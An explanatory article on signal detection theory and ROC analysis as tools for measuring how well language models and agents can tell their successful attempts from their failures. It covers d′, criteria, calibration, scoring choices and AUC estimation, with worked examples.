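# Signal detection theory as a way to measure how well an agent judges its own competence

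## What signal detection theory measures

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how an observer decides between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. For example, a radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or static, and a radiologist whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. The theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate separately how well the observer can tell the two possibilities apart and how ready the observer is to say "yes". Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to study perception and memory. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to find out whether they can tell the tasks they will get right from those they will get wrong.

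A plain score mixes a person's ability to recognize what they have seen with their tendency to say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but the person may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says "yes" to every face. We cannot tell which from the data because the test included no new faces.

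### An old/new memory test

In a recognition memory test, a participant studies 100 words, then sees them mixed with 100 unstudied words, one at a time, and calls each word "old" or "new". The studied words are the signals and the unstudied words are the noise. Saying "old" to a studied word is a hit, and saying "new" to it is a miss. Saying "old" to an unstudied word is a false alarm, and saying "new" to it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of studied words called "old", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unstudied words called "old". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine all four rates.

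In the model, each word evokes some strength of evidence, here a feeling of familiarity. Studied words feel more familiar on average, but the strength varies. The participant's attention may have wandered while a studied word was on the screen, and an unstudied word may happen to feel familiar. In the simplest version of the theory, called the equal-variance Gaussian model, the strengths for unstudied words follow a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution), and the strengths for studied words follow a second bell curve with the same spread and a higher mean.

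Because the two curves overlap, no rule can avoid every mistake. The participant settles on a level of evidence, the criterion, and says "old" whenever a word exceeds it. H is the portion of the signal curve above the criterion, and F is the portion of the noise curve above it. On this account, errors need not be guesses, since a false alarm happens when a new word feels familiar enough to exceed the criterion.

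Sensitivity is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ (say "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The criterion lies z(H) below the signal mean and −z(F) above the noise mean. The formula adds these two distances to get the gap between the means, z(H) − z(F).

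A second formula locates the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure c is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the means, where the curves cross and neither answer has an advantage. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means a lenient observer who says "old" readily, and a positive c means a strict one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the reading, so the sign convention is worth checking before comparing published values.

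### One memory, four sets of answers

Suppose four people have equally good memories, with d′ = 2, and differ only in where they put the criterion. The model fixes what each of them will do on a test with equal numbers of old and new words:

| Observer | c | H | F | "Old" answers that are right | All answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | +0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 91% | 81% |
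| Neutral | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 84% |
| Lenient | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 75% | 81% |
| Very lenient | −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 66% | 74% |

These people have identical memories on this model, but other measures make them look different. The very lenient person has the highest hit rate, but that person's "old" answers are the least trustworthy. Overall accuracy is ten points higher for the neutral observer than for the very lenient one. Wixted, who compares that pair, notes that a researcher could easily conclude that the very lenient observer has the worse memory.

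In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials. These counts give H = 0.783 and F = 0.35, with z-scores of 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is 1.17. By the formula above, c is −0.20, which is a slightly lenient criterion.

The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the matching z-score is infinite. A common correction is to add half a trial to each of the four cells of the table (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) before computing the rates. In Landy's example, this lowers d′ only slightly, to 1.15. The effect is much larger with few trials, because the added half-trials make up a good part of the data.

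In practice, d′ and the criterion separate fairly cleanly, according to Ashby and Wenger (2023), who draw on decades of perception experiments in *Statistical decision theory*. Making the signal stronger mainly affects d′, while changing the rewards and penalties for different answers mainly affects the criterion. Separating the two also helps in choosing remedies for poor performance. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were to blame.

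A moving criterion leaves d′ unchanged only if both distributions are normal and have the same variance. A single pair of rates cannot test either assumption, because the model has two free parameters and so fits any pair perfectly. Testing the model requires graded ratings, which give several pairs of rates from the same observer. The equal-variance version tends to fail that test in recognition memory, where Yonelinas (1994) notes that the symmetrical ROC curves it predicts are rarely found. A d′ from one pair of rates is therefore best treated as an approximation whose error depends on where the criterion was.

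### From radar to machine learning

The idea that evidence is noisy dates back at least to 1860, when Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next. The terms "hit" and "false alarm" seem to have come from the Second World War, when, as Ashby and Wenger recount, crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. In *The theory of signal detectability* (1954), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox described the engineer's problem in general form, in which an observer receives a voltage that varies over time and has to decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise.

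Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied signal detection theory to people looking for flashes of light against a uniformly lit background. The older account of perception assumed a fixed sensory threshold, below which a person did not detect the light. The new theory replaced that threshold with a criterion that the observer chooses and can move. James Egan applied the theory to recognition memory in 1958, and David Green and John Swets published its standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. Diagnostic medicine adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to evaluate tests for disease. Machine learning now uses its main graph, the ROC curve, to compare classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. Most machine learning work uses only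 the curve and the area under it, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits the full model to language models, including the evidence distributions and the criterion.

### The agent as observer

To test whether an agent can judge its own competence, researchers use the same signal detection model but change what counts as a signal. The agent attempts a set of tasks or questions, each of which is a trial. On every trial it gives a confidence rating, which is a graded estimate that it is right or will succeed. A check independent of the rating then records whether it succeeded.

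| | Memory test | Agent judging itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal trial | A studied word | A task on which the agent succeeds |
| Noise trial | An unstudied word | A task on which it fails |
| Evidence | Familiarity | Confidence rating |
| Hit | "Old" to a studied word | Confidence above the criterion on a success |
| Miss | "New" to a studied word | Confidence below the criterion on a success |
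| False alarm | "Old" to an unstudied word | Confidence above the criterion on a failure |
| Correct rejection | "New" to an unstudied word | Confidence below the criterion on a failure |

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies this scheme to language models that answer factual questions. It uses as evidence the log-probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer, averaged over the length of the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a cruder measure, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether its answer was correct. The hit rate is the chance of a "yes" after a correct answer, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of a "yes" after an incorrect one.

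When an agent gives a yes/no answer, it sets the criterion itself, so its readiness to say "yes" is built into the data. A graded rating lets whoever uses the agent set the criterion instead, based on how serious each kind of error is.

Separating sensitivity from criterion also makes the term "overconfidence" more precise. Imagine two agents that each attempt 200 tasks and succeed on 100. Both correctly claim success on 93 of their successes, but the first also claims success on 31 of its failures, and the second on 69. Both are too lenient, but the first has a d′ of about 2 and the second about 1. If each moved to a neutral criterion, the first would wrongly claim success on 16 of its 100 failures, while the second would still do so on 31 and would deny 31 of its successes. A stricter instruction might be most of what the first agent needs, but the second needs better evidence about its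 own performance.

Researchers who use signal detection theory to study an agent's self-knowledge can't set the number of signal and noise trials, as they can in a memory experiment by choosing how many words are old and how many are new. The agent's successes are the signal trials and its failures are the noise trials, so its performance determines how many there are of each. An agent that succeeds on 98 tasks out of 100 leaves only two noise trials, so its false-alarm rate at any criterion can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A highly competent agent may therefore provide very little data for measuring its self-knowledge.

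### Judgments about the world and judgments about oneself

A type-1 judgment is about the world, such as whether a word was on the list, and a type-2 judgment is about whether the observer's own type-1 judgment was right. The memory test above measures type-1 sensitivity, while comparing the agent's confidence ratings with its successes and failures measures type-2 sensitivity. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between accuracy on the task and the ability to monitor that accuracy.

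An agent can be good at answering questions but bad at telling which of its answers are right, or the reverse. A model might answer 95% of questions correctly but assign just as much confidence to its wrong answers. A much weaker model might get most questions wrong but assign more confidence to every right answer than to any wrong one.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) takes both measurements from the same kind of trial. The models judged whether they had imagined or perceived an item, and rated their confidence. For the type-1 measure, the researchers made each rating positive if the judgment was "imagined" and negative if it was "perceived", then tested how well the signed ratings separated imagined items from perceived ones. For the type-2 measure, they dropped the signs and tested how well confidence alone separated correct judgments from incorrect ones. In the first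 experiment, d′ was misleading because the hit rate was so near its ceiling that differences in d′ reflected how conservatively the models responded, which d′ is meant to exclude.

Both measures in that study are areas under ROC curves. The type-2 area, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It doesn't require the ratings to form two bell curves of equal width, which an agent's ratings may not do.

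### Calibration is a separate property

Many confidence ratings are probabilities, which can also be checked for calibration. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Being calibrated is different from knowing which tasks will succeed.

An agent that attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 70, and gives a rating of 70% every time is perfectly calibrated. Its ratings match its average success rate, but they can't be used to tell the 30 failures from the successes. With the criterion at 60%, every task passes, so H and F are both 1. At 80%, no task passes, and both are 0. No criterion lets through a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and the AUC is 0.5, the value at which confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

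Conversely, suppose a second agent with the same 70 successes gives 52% on every success and 51% on every failure. These estimates are badly off as probabilities, since every task it rates at 52% succeeds and every task it rates at 51% fails. But they separate successes from failures perfectly, so the AUC is 1.

A more ordinary agent falls between the two. Suppose it rates 60 tasks at 90%, of which 54 succeed, and 40 tasks at 40%, of which 16 succeed. It again has 70 successes and perfect calibration, but this time the ratings carry information about individual tasks. A criterion at 50% gives a hit rate of 54 in 70, or 0.77, and a false-alarm rate of 6 in 30, or 0.20, for a d′ of about 1.6. Halving every rating would ruin the calibration, but a criterion at 30% would then sort the tasks exactly as before, leaving d′ unchanged.

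Poor calibration of this kind is easy to correct. If past trials show that an agent succeeded 90% of the time when it stated 45%, a stated 45% can be read as 90%. This correction doesn't help with an agent that always answers 70%, because every trial would still get the same number after relabelling.

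## Choosing what the agent judges, how success is scored and how confidence is recorded

Before collecting confidence ratings, researchers have to decide what question the agent is answering, who or what determines whether it succeeded, and which of its outputs counts as its confidence. Two studies of the same agent can report quite different hit and false-alarm rates because they made these choices differently.

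### What to ask the agent

Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It has written 30 separate patches from this starting point, and 12 of them passed. Its next patch fails, but it may run the tests and revise its work before submitting, and 70% of runs that begin with a failed patch end in success. The agent could be asked at least four questions about this task, each with a different correct answer.

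| Question | Correct answer | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this answer right? | No | Today's patch fails the tests |
| Could I answer this? | 40% of the time | 12 of 30 patches passed |
| Will this attempt succeed? | Probably (70%) | Earlier runs that began with a failed patch |
| Can this task be done at all? | Yes | Some patches pass |

A researcher who asks the agent one of these questions but scores its answer against another will count some correct judgments as errors. Suppose the agent rightly says that a task can be done, and the researcher scores that rating by whether the agent's own attempt succeeded. Every failed attempt at a feasible task then counts as a false alarm. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. In their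 example, a user asks for eleven lost records when only five ever existed, so no agent could recover them all. They test judgments of feasibility with matched pairs of feasible and blocked tasks.

Current agents often miss that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of the resulting tasks were impossible. Nine models judged each task before starting it, and they wrongly called between 23.5% and 73.9% of the impossible tasks feasible. These figures are only false-alarm rates, so an agent that called every task impossible would score 0%.

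### P(True) and P(IK)

The standard measures for "is this answer right?" and "could I answer this?" come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the first question, the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, it was typically close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks, but less on longer ones such as writing code.

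P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and treated the share that were right as the true value. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.86. Trained only on TriviaQA, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding the other tasks to the training raised the Python score to 0.88 and the last-word score to 0.85.

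A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which it would get right about three-quarters of the time by picking numbers at random. They also point out that a P(IK) predictor might learn only how hard a question is in general. To partly address this, they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' predictions about their own behaviour fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Asking a model "Could I answer this?" may therefore measure its knowledge of AI models in general.

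Later work has changed both measures. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained P(IK) classifiers for newer models on a single question set and found some transfer to other tasks and difficulty levels. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) replaced P(True) with a question about whether the information given so far is enough to show that an answer is the only correct one, so a lucky guess can be right and still fail.

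Researchers can also skip the training and ask the model directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models stated their probability of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before giving its estimate. It would then be judging a finished answer, which is different and probably easier.

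### How to decide whether the agent succeeded

Code can be labelled by running tests, which are repeatable but cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Written answers can be compared with a reference answer, or judged by people or a second language model. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text and found that 26 used a model judge, 19 measured word overlap with a reference, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 6 used human marking. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked them against human judgments.

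Text matching takes little compute, but it rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, describes a scorer that rejected "ln|x| + C" because the answer key had "ln(x)", yet accepted 2.7141 for 2.7183. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, 83 were correct. An early scorer in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* missed many correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap measure marked 25.9% of a model's answers correct and left 36.5% undecided, while a model judge marked 54.6% correct. The change of scorer moved the AUC from 0.571 to 0.599, although the confidence ratings stayed the same.

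Model judges generally do better, but they need checking. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that two judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 answers. In a manual audit of another 100, under 6% of the labels differed from a person's. However, a judge may give a different verdict when it scores the same answer again, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can improve a favoured method's ranking through their choice of scorer. Human markers also disagree. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, Ilia and Aziz's two annotators agreed at 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

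### How wrong labels distort the rates

Scoring errors can lower d′ even when the agent's confidence ratings stay the same. Suppose an agent has 100 successes and 100 failures, and 80 of the successes and 20 of the failures pass the confidence criterion. H is 0.80, F is 0.20 and d′ is 1.68. If the scorer mislabels one trial in five, regardless of confidence, then 80 of the 100 trials it labels as successes are real successes, and 64 of those pass the criterion. The other 20 are failures, and 4 of those pass, so H falls to 0.68. By the same arithmetic, F rises to 0.32, and d′ drops to 0.94.

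Scoring errors that correlate with the agent's ratings can have the opposite effect. Suppose the scorer's only mistakes are to mark as wrong 20 long, correct answers that the agent had rated below the criterion. H is now 80 out of 80 and F is 20 out of 120, so the agent's self-judgment looks almost perfect.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* how labelling errors affect the AUC. Errors that are independent of the ratings pull it towards 0.5 without favouring any method of rating confidence, while errors that share a bias with the ratings can raise or lower it. They found that answer length causes such a bias, because multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence and some overlap scorers also mark long answers down. Answer length alone, used as a confidence rating, did well when overlap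 scorers supplied the labels but came last when model judges did. They therefore recommend model judges, but warn that using the same model as judge and as the source of the rating could reintroduce a shared bias.

Labeling errors also lower the scores of the best confidence ratings the most, because those ratings start with the highest scores. When Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence measures, the one that ranked first under human marking often ranked fourth to sixth under a poor scorer.

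### Attempts that never finish

Some attempts produce nothing to score, and how to treat them depends on what the agent was asked to judge. If it was predicting whether its attempt would succeed, running out of time or steps counts as a failure, and dropping the trial would inflate its accuracy. If it was judging whether an answer is right, a refusal leaves no answer to judge. A crash in the test software is not evidence about the agent, so the experimenter should rerun that trial.

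Cacioli excludes refusals and unreadable answers and reports how many there were. Cacioli adopted this rule because an earlier version of the study had mistakenly scored 71 refusals by the model DeepSeek-R1 as confident errors, and so reported that the model was more confident when wrong than when right. Missing confidence ratings can also be recorded as real data. For another model, the software filled in a rating of 50 on 980 of 1,500 trials because it couldn't find a number in the output.

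Excluding such trials can itself introduce bias. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), the software failed to read 18.8% of correct trials but only 10.1% of incorrect ones. The results should therefore include the number of exclusions, split by success and failure where the label is known.

### Where the confidence rating comes from

| Source | Cost | Access needed |
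| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing, or one short extra query for P(True) | Log-probabilities |
| Stated number | A few words of output | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | Often 10 to 20 answers per question | Text only |
| Classifier on activations | Labelled trials for training, then one pass over the question | The model's internal states |

The choice of confidence measure often depends on what the model's interface exposes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that some commercial interfaces return a limited number of log-probabilities, and that most widely used ones don't expose internal states. A limited number is enough for P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the 20 most likely tokens and reads the probability of the "true" option. The probability of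 the answer itself is harder to interpret, because a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same correct answer, making each look unlikely. P(True) avoids this problem by offering two fixed labels.

Agreement among samples works as a confidence measure with any model, but 20 samples allow at most 21 different ratings, and a model that repeats the same mistake will receive a high confidence rating. The working time also adds up quickly for agents, since 20 samples of a three-hour task take 60 hours in total.

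A trained classifier takes little compute to run. The one in *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses activations, the numbers passing through the model's layers, taken after the question and before any answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach and also compares its classifier with predictors given only the prompt's length or its words. A classifier that does no better than these may only have learned what hard questions look like. Even a good classifier shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the agent may not use it when deciding what to do.

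### How the rating scale changes the result

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires the least access to the model, and most studies ask for a number between 0 and 100. Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether that scale is a good choice in *Beyond 0–100* (the current version of *Rescaling confidence*). Six models answered 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 maths problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and gave a whole-number confidence rating with each answer. Dai and Wang changed the range of the scale but kept the wording of the request the same.

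On the 0–100 confidence scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and answered only 79% of those correctly.

Dai and Wang then added a seventh model and compared scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The 0–20 scale gave the highest sensitivity for every model, and 0–5 the lowest. Averaged over the seven models, sensitivity was 1.34 on the 0–5 scale, 1.59 on 0–20 and 1.51 on 0–100. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 gave worse results because the models' ratings still clustered near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, most ratings were still multiples of five, and one model gave 21.2% of its ratings outside the range.

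The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 is consistent but small, and it may partly reflect the way the study measured it.

 

The researchers call their measure meta-d′, but they compute it by applying the d′ formula to the shares of right and wrong answers rated above a single cut-off, set at 90% or 95% of the scale. The 90% cut-off includes ratings of 19 and 20 on one scale and 91 and up on the other. Since a d′ from a single cut-off can shift with the criterion, some of the difference between the scales could come from where the cut-off fell. Comparing AUCs from the raw ratings on each scale would be a better test.

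### Why ties limit the curve

A criterion can separate two trials only if their ratings differ. Suppose an agent rates 90 of its 100 successes and 70 of its 100 failures at 95, and everything else lower. The strictest criterion that accepts any trials gives a hit rate of H = 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of F = 0.70. Someone who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 0.10 has no usable criterion, because every criterion accepts or rejects all 160 tied trials together.

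The ties also fix most of the AUC. Of all the possible pairs of one success and one failure, 63% are tied at 95 and count half. The success has the higher rating in another 27%, and a low-rated success is paired with a failure rated 95 in 7%. Only the remaining 3% depend on how the agent rated the other 40 trials, so the AUC must lie between 0.585 and 0.615.

In practice, a model's confidence ratings can cluster at a few values. In the seven small models that Cacioli tested for *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, an average of 91.7% of stated ratings were 95 or higher. The AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but they depended largely on the few trials with lower ratings. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found that a larger model, Mistral-Medium-2508, used essentially two points of a five-point scale on one task. Two values give only one point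 between the corners of the curve, the same as a yes/no answer.

Changing the format may not help. When the small models had to choose among ten verbal categories instead of giving a number, five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. A less disruptive remedy, where log-probabilities are available, is to average over the numbers the model might have given. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model choose a digit from 0 to 9, treats each digit as the middle of its band (9 stands for 0.95), and weights the bands by their probabilities. A model that puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 7 gets a rating of 0.87, while one that is certain of 9 gets 0.95, although both would have stated 9.

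### A protocol for recording the choices

The list below adapts the reporting table in Cacioli's *Screen Before You Interpret* for agents. It is best to fill in the first four items before looking at any results.

1. **Question.** Give the exact wording, when the agent answered it, and whether it could reason or use tools first.
2. **Attempt.** Give the model version, sampling settings, tools, and time or step limit.
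3. **Success label.** State the scoring rule and any cut-off. Check a sample by hand, and count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.
4. **Unfinished trials.** State the rule for refusals, timeouts, crashes and unreadable output, then report the number of each.
5. **Rating.** Give the source and scale, the number of distinct values used, and the share of trials at the commonest value. State whether a rating equal to the criterion passes.
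6. **Counts.** Report the number of successes and failures left after exclusions.

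## Drawing the ROC curve and computing the area under it

Once every trial has a confidence rating and a success label, drawing the ROC curve takes only counting and division. In the rating method, the researcher places a criterion at each step of the rating scale in turn and counts the trials that would pass, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each step. In *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory*, Pollack (1964) used the area under a curve built from ratings to score memory experiments.

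### From ratings to a curve

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, succeeds on 100 of them, and rates its confidence in each from 6 (most confident) to 1 (least). Each row gives H and F for a criterion that accepts that rating or higher.

| Rating | Successes | Failures | H | F | Area of strip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02000 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05000 |
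| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10125 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.12000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.18000 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29250 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | | 0.76375 |

The strictest criterion accepts only the trials rated 6, which include 40 successes and 10 failures. Lowering it by one step adds the trials rated 5, bringing the totals to 60 successes and 20 failures, and each further step adds the next rating down. The bottom row includes every trial, so both rates are 1 whatever the agent did. Six ratings therefore give five informative points, and in general, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, r ratings give r − 1.

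The ROC curve plots F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the criterion is so strict that no rating meets it. This agent's curve rises steeply to a hit rate of 0.40 at a false-alarm rate of 0.10, then flattens as it approaches (1, 1). If the ratings had nothing to do with success, the points would lie near the diagonal, where H equals F.

Joining the points with straight lines and dropping a vertical line from each point to the horizontal axis cuts the area under the curve into strips. Each strip is a trapezoid, except the leftmost, which is a triangle. The area of a strip is its width times its average height. The strip for rating 4 runs from F = 0.20 to F = 0.35, a width of 0.15, while H rises from 0.60 to 0.75, an average of 0.675. Its area is 0.15 × 0.675, or 0.10125. The areas of the six strips add up to 0.764.

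### The same number from counting pairs

Comparing every success with every failure gives a second way to compute the AUC. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 6,975 of them, the failure has it in 1,700, and 1,325 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 7,637.5 out of 10,000, which is again 0.764. Statisticians call this count the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic.

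The two methods agree because each strip's area is the share of pairs it contributes. The strip for rating 4 covers the 15 failures with that rating. Sixty successes outrank each of those failures and 15 tie with it, so the strip contributes 15 × (60 + 7.5) = 1,012.5 pairs. Dividing by the 10,000 pairs in total gives 0.10125, the area of the strip. The rectangle at the bottom of the strip represents the pairs in which the success has the higher rating, and the triangle on top represents half of the ties.

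Dropping the ties instead would give 6,975 out of 8,675, or 0.804, which overstates how well the agent judges itself. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show the same problem with gamma, a measure that leaves out ties and is used in many studies of people's confidence in their own memory. In their made-up data for one person, gamma rose from 0.904 with the ratings sorted into ten bins to 0.932 with two, so the person looked better at self-judgment when the ratings held less information.

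The trapezoid area errs in the other direction, because its straight lines run below what may be a smooth curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example in which a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-level scale. The trapezoids gave an area of 0.893, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The shortfall grows as the scale gets coarser, and it depends on where the cutoffs fall. If the agent in the table above had said only "yes" or "no", its area would have been 0.70 with "yes" standing for ratings of 4 and up, and 0.65 with "yes" standing only for ratings of 6.

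Two agents with the same ability can get different areas because they use the scale differently. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated people taking a memory test twice with a six-level scale, with the same sensitivity but different criteria each time. When the criteria moved by 0.7 standard deviations and each experiment had 100 people and 256 trials per condition, a standard statistical test found a difference in trapezoid area in nearly every experiment, even though sensitivity had not changed. They recommend da, a relative of d′ that allows for unequal variances, but it assumes bell curves and did poorly in simulations without them. An agent's ratings may not follow bell curves either, so the trapezoid area still seems a reasonable default for agents as long as the ratings are fine-grained. If two agents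 each use only three or four values, a small difference in area may just reflect how they use the scale.

### Green's area theorem

The psychologist David Green found that the area under the ROC curve also equals the share of correct choices an observer makes when shown two items at once, one signal and one noise, and asked which is the signal. This holds if the observer always picks the item with the stronger evidence.

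To see why, take any noise item and call its strength x. The observer chooses correctly if the signal item is stronger than x. The chance of that is the portion of the signal distribution above x, which is also the hit rate for a criterion placed at x. The share of correct choices is therefore the average hit rate over criteria placed at the strength of each noise item. Lowering the criterion past each noise item raises F by the same small step, so this is also the average height of the curve across all values of F. The horizontal axis has length 1, so the average height equals the area.

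The argument does not depend on the shape of the two distributions. Hanley and McNeil cite a recognition memory experiment by Green and Moses in which the two measures also agreed for real observers. For the agent in the table, the theorem means that someone choosing between a task the agent will complete and one it will fail would choose correctly 76% of the time by picking the task with the higher rating and tossing a coin for ties. The agent itself might do better or worse if it saw both tasks side by side, since it could then compare them directly.

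In the equal-variance model, the theorem also links the AUC to d′. Measure strength in standard deviations, with the noise mean at 0 and the signal mean at d′. The signal item's strength minus the noise item's strength then follows a bell curve with mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The observer is correct whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

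AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z, turning a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. For d′ = 2, the point is 2/1.414 = 1.414 and the AUC is 0.92. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76 and a d′ of 0 gives 0.5. The five points in the table yield d′ values between 1.03 and 1.12, which average 1.07. The formula turns that into an AUC of 0.775, slightly above the trapezoid figure, as one would expect if the true curve is smooth.

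### What the area leaves out

The pair count uses only the order of the ratings, so squaring positive ratings or taking their logarithms doesn't change the AUC. We can therefore compare log-probabilities with stated percentages, or with labels such as "fairly sure", even though they have no units in common. But the AUC can't reveal poor calibration, which matters to anyone who will accept at most a 10% risk of failure.

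The base rate of success doesn't affect the curve either, because H is a share of the successes and F is a share of the failures. If the agent in the table had ten times as many failures, spread over the ratings in the same way, its curve would stay the same. This helps when comparing agents that succeed at different rates. But for a person who acts on the agent's 6s, the success rate would fall from 80% (40 of 50 tasks) to 29% (40 of 140).

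The AUC doesn't depend on the agent's criterion. An agent that claims success far too readily can still have a high AUC if its ratings separate its successes from its failures. This is fair if someone else will set the threshold, but less helpful if the threshold is already fixed. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Two of them, Mercury Decide and Clef, both had an AUC of 0.865 on 1,273 questions. But when they gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90, Mercury Decide was wrong 7.4% of the time and Clef 3.4%. Anyone who planned to accept answers at 0.90 would much prefer Clef because of this difference, which the AUC doesn't measure.

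### How precise is the estimate?

An AUC from 200 trials would come out somewhat differently on another 200. The standard way to calculate the margin of error comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. Give each success a score equal to the share of failures that it outranks, with ties counting half. In the table, a success with a rating of 6 scores 0.95 and one with a rating of 1 scores 0.15. Then give each failure the share of successes that outrank it. Either set of scores averages 0.764, and their spread gives the uncertainty:

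variance of AUC = (variance of success scores ÷ number of successes) + (variance of failure scores ÷ number of failures)

The two variances here are 0.052 and 0.058. Dividing each by 100, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033, so the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.83.

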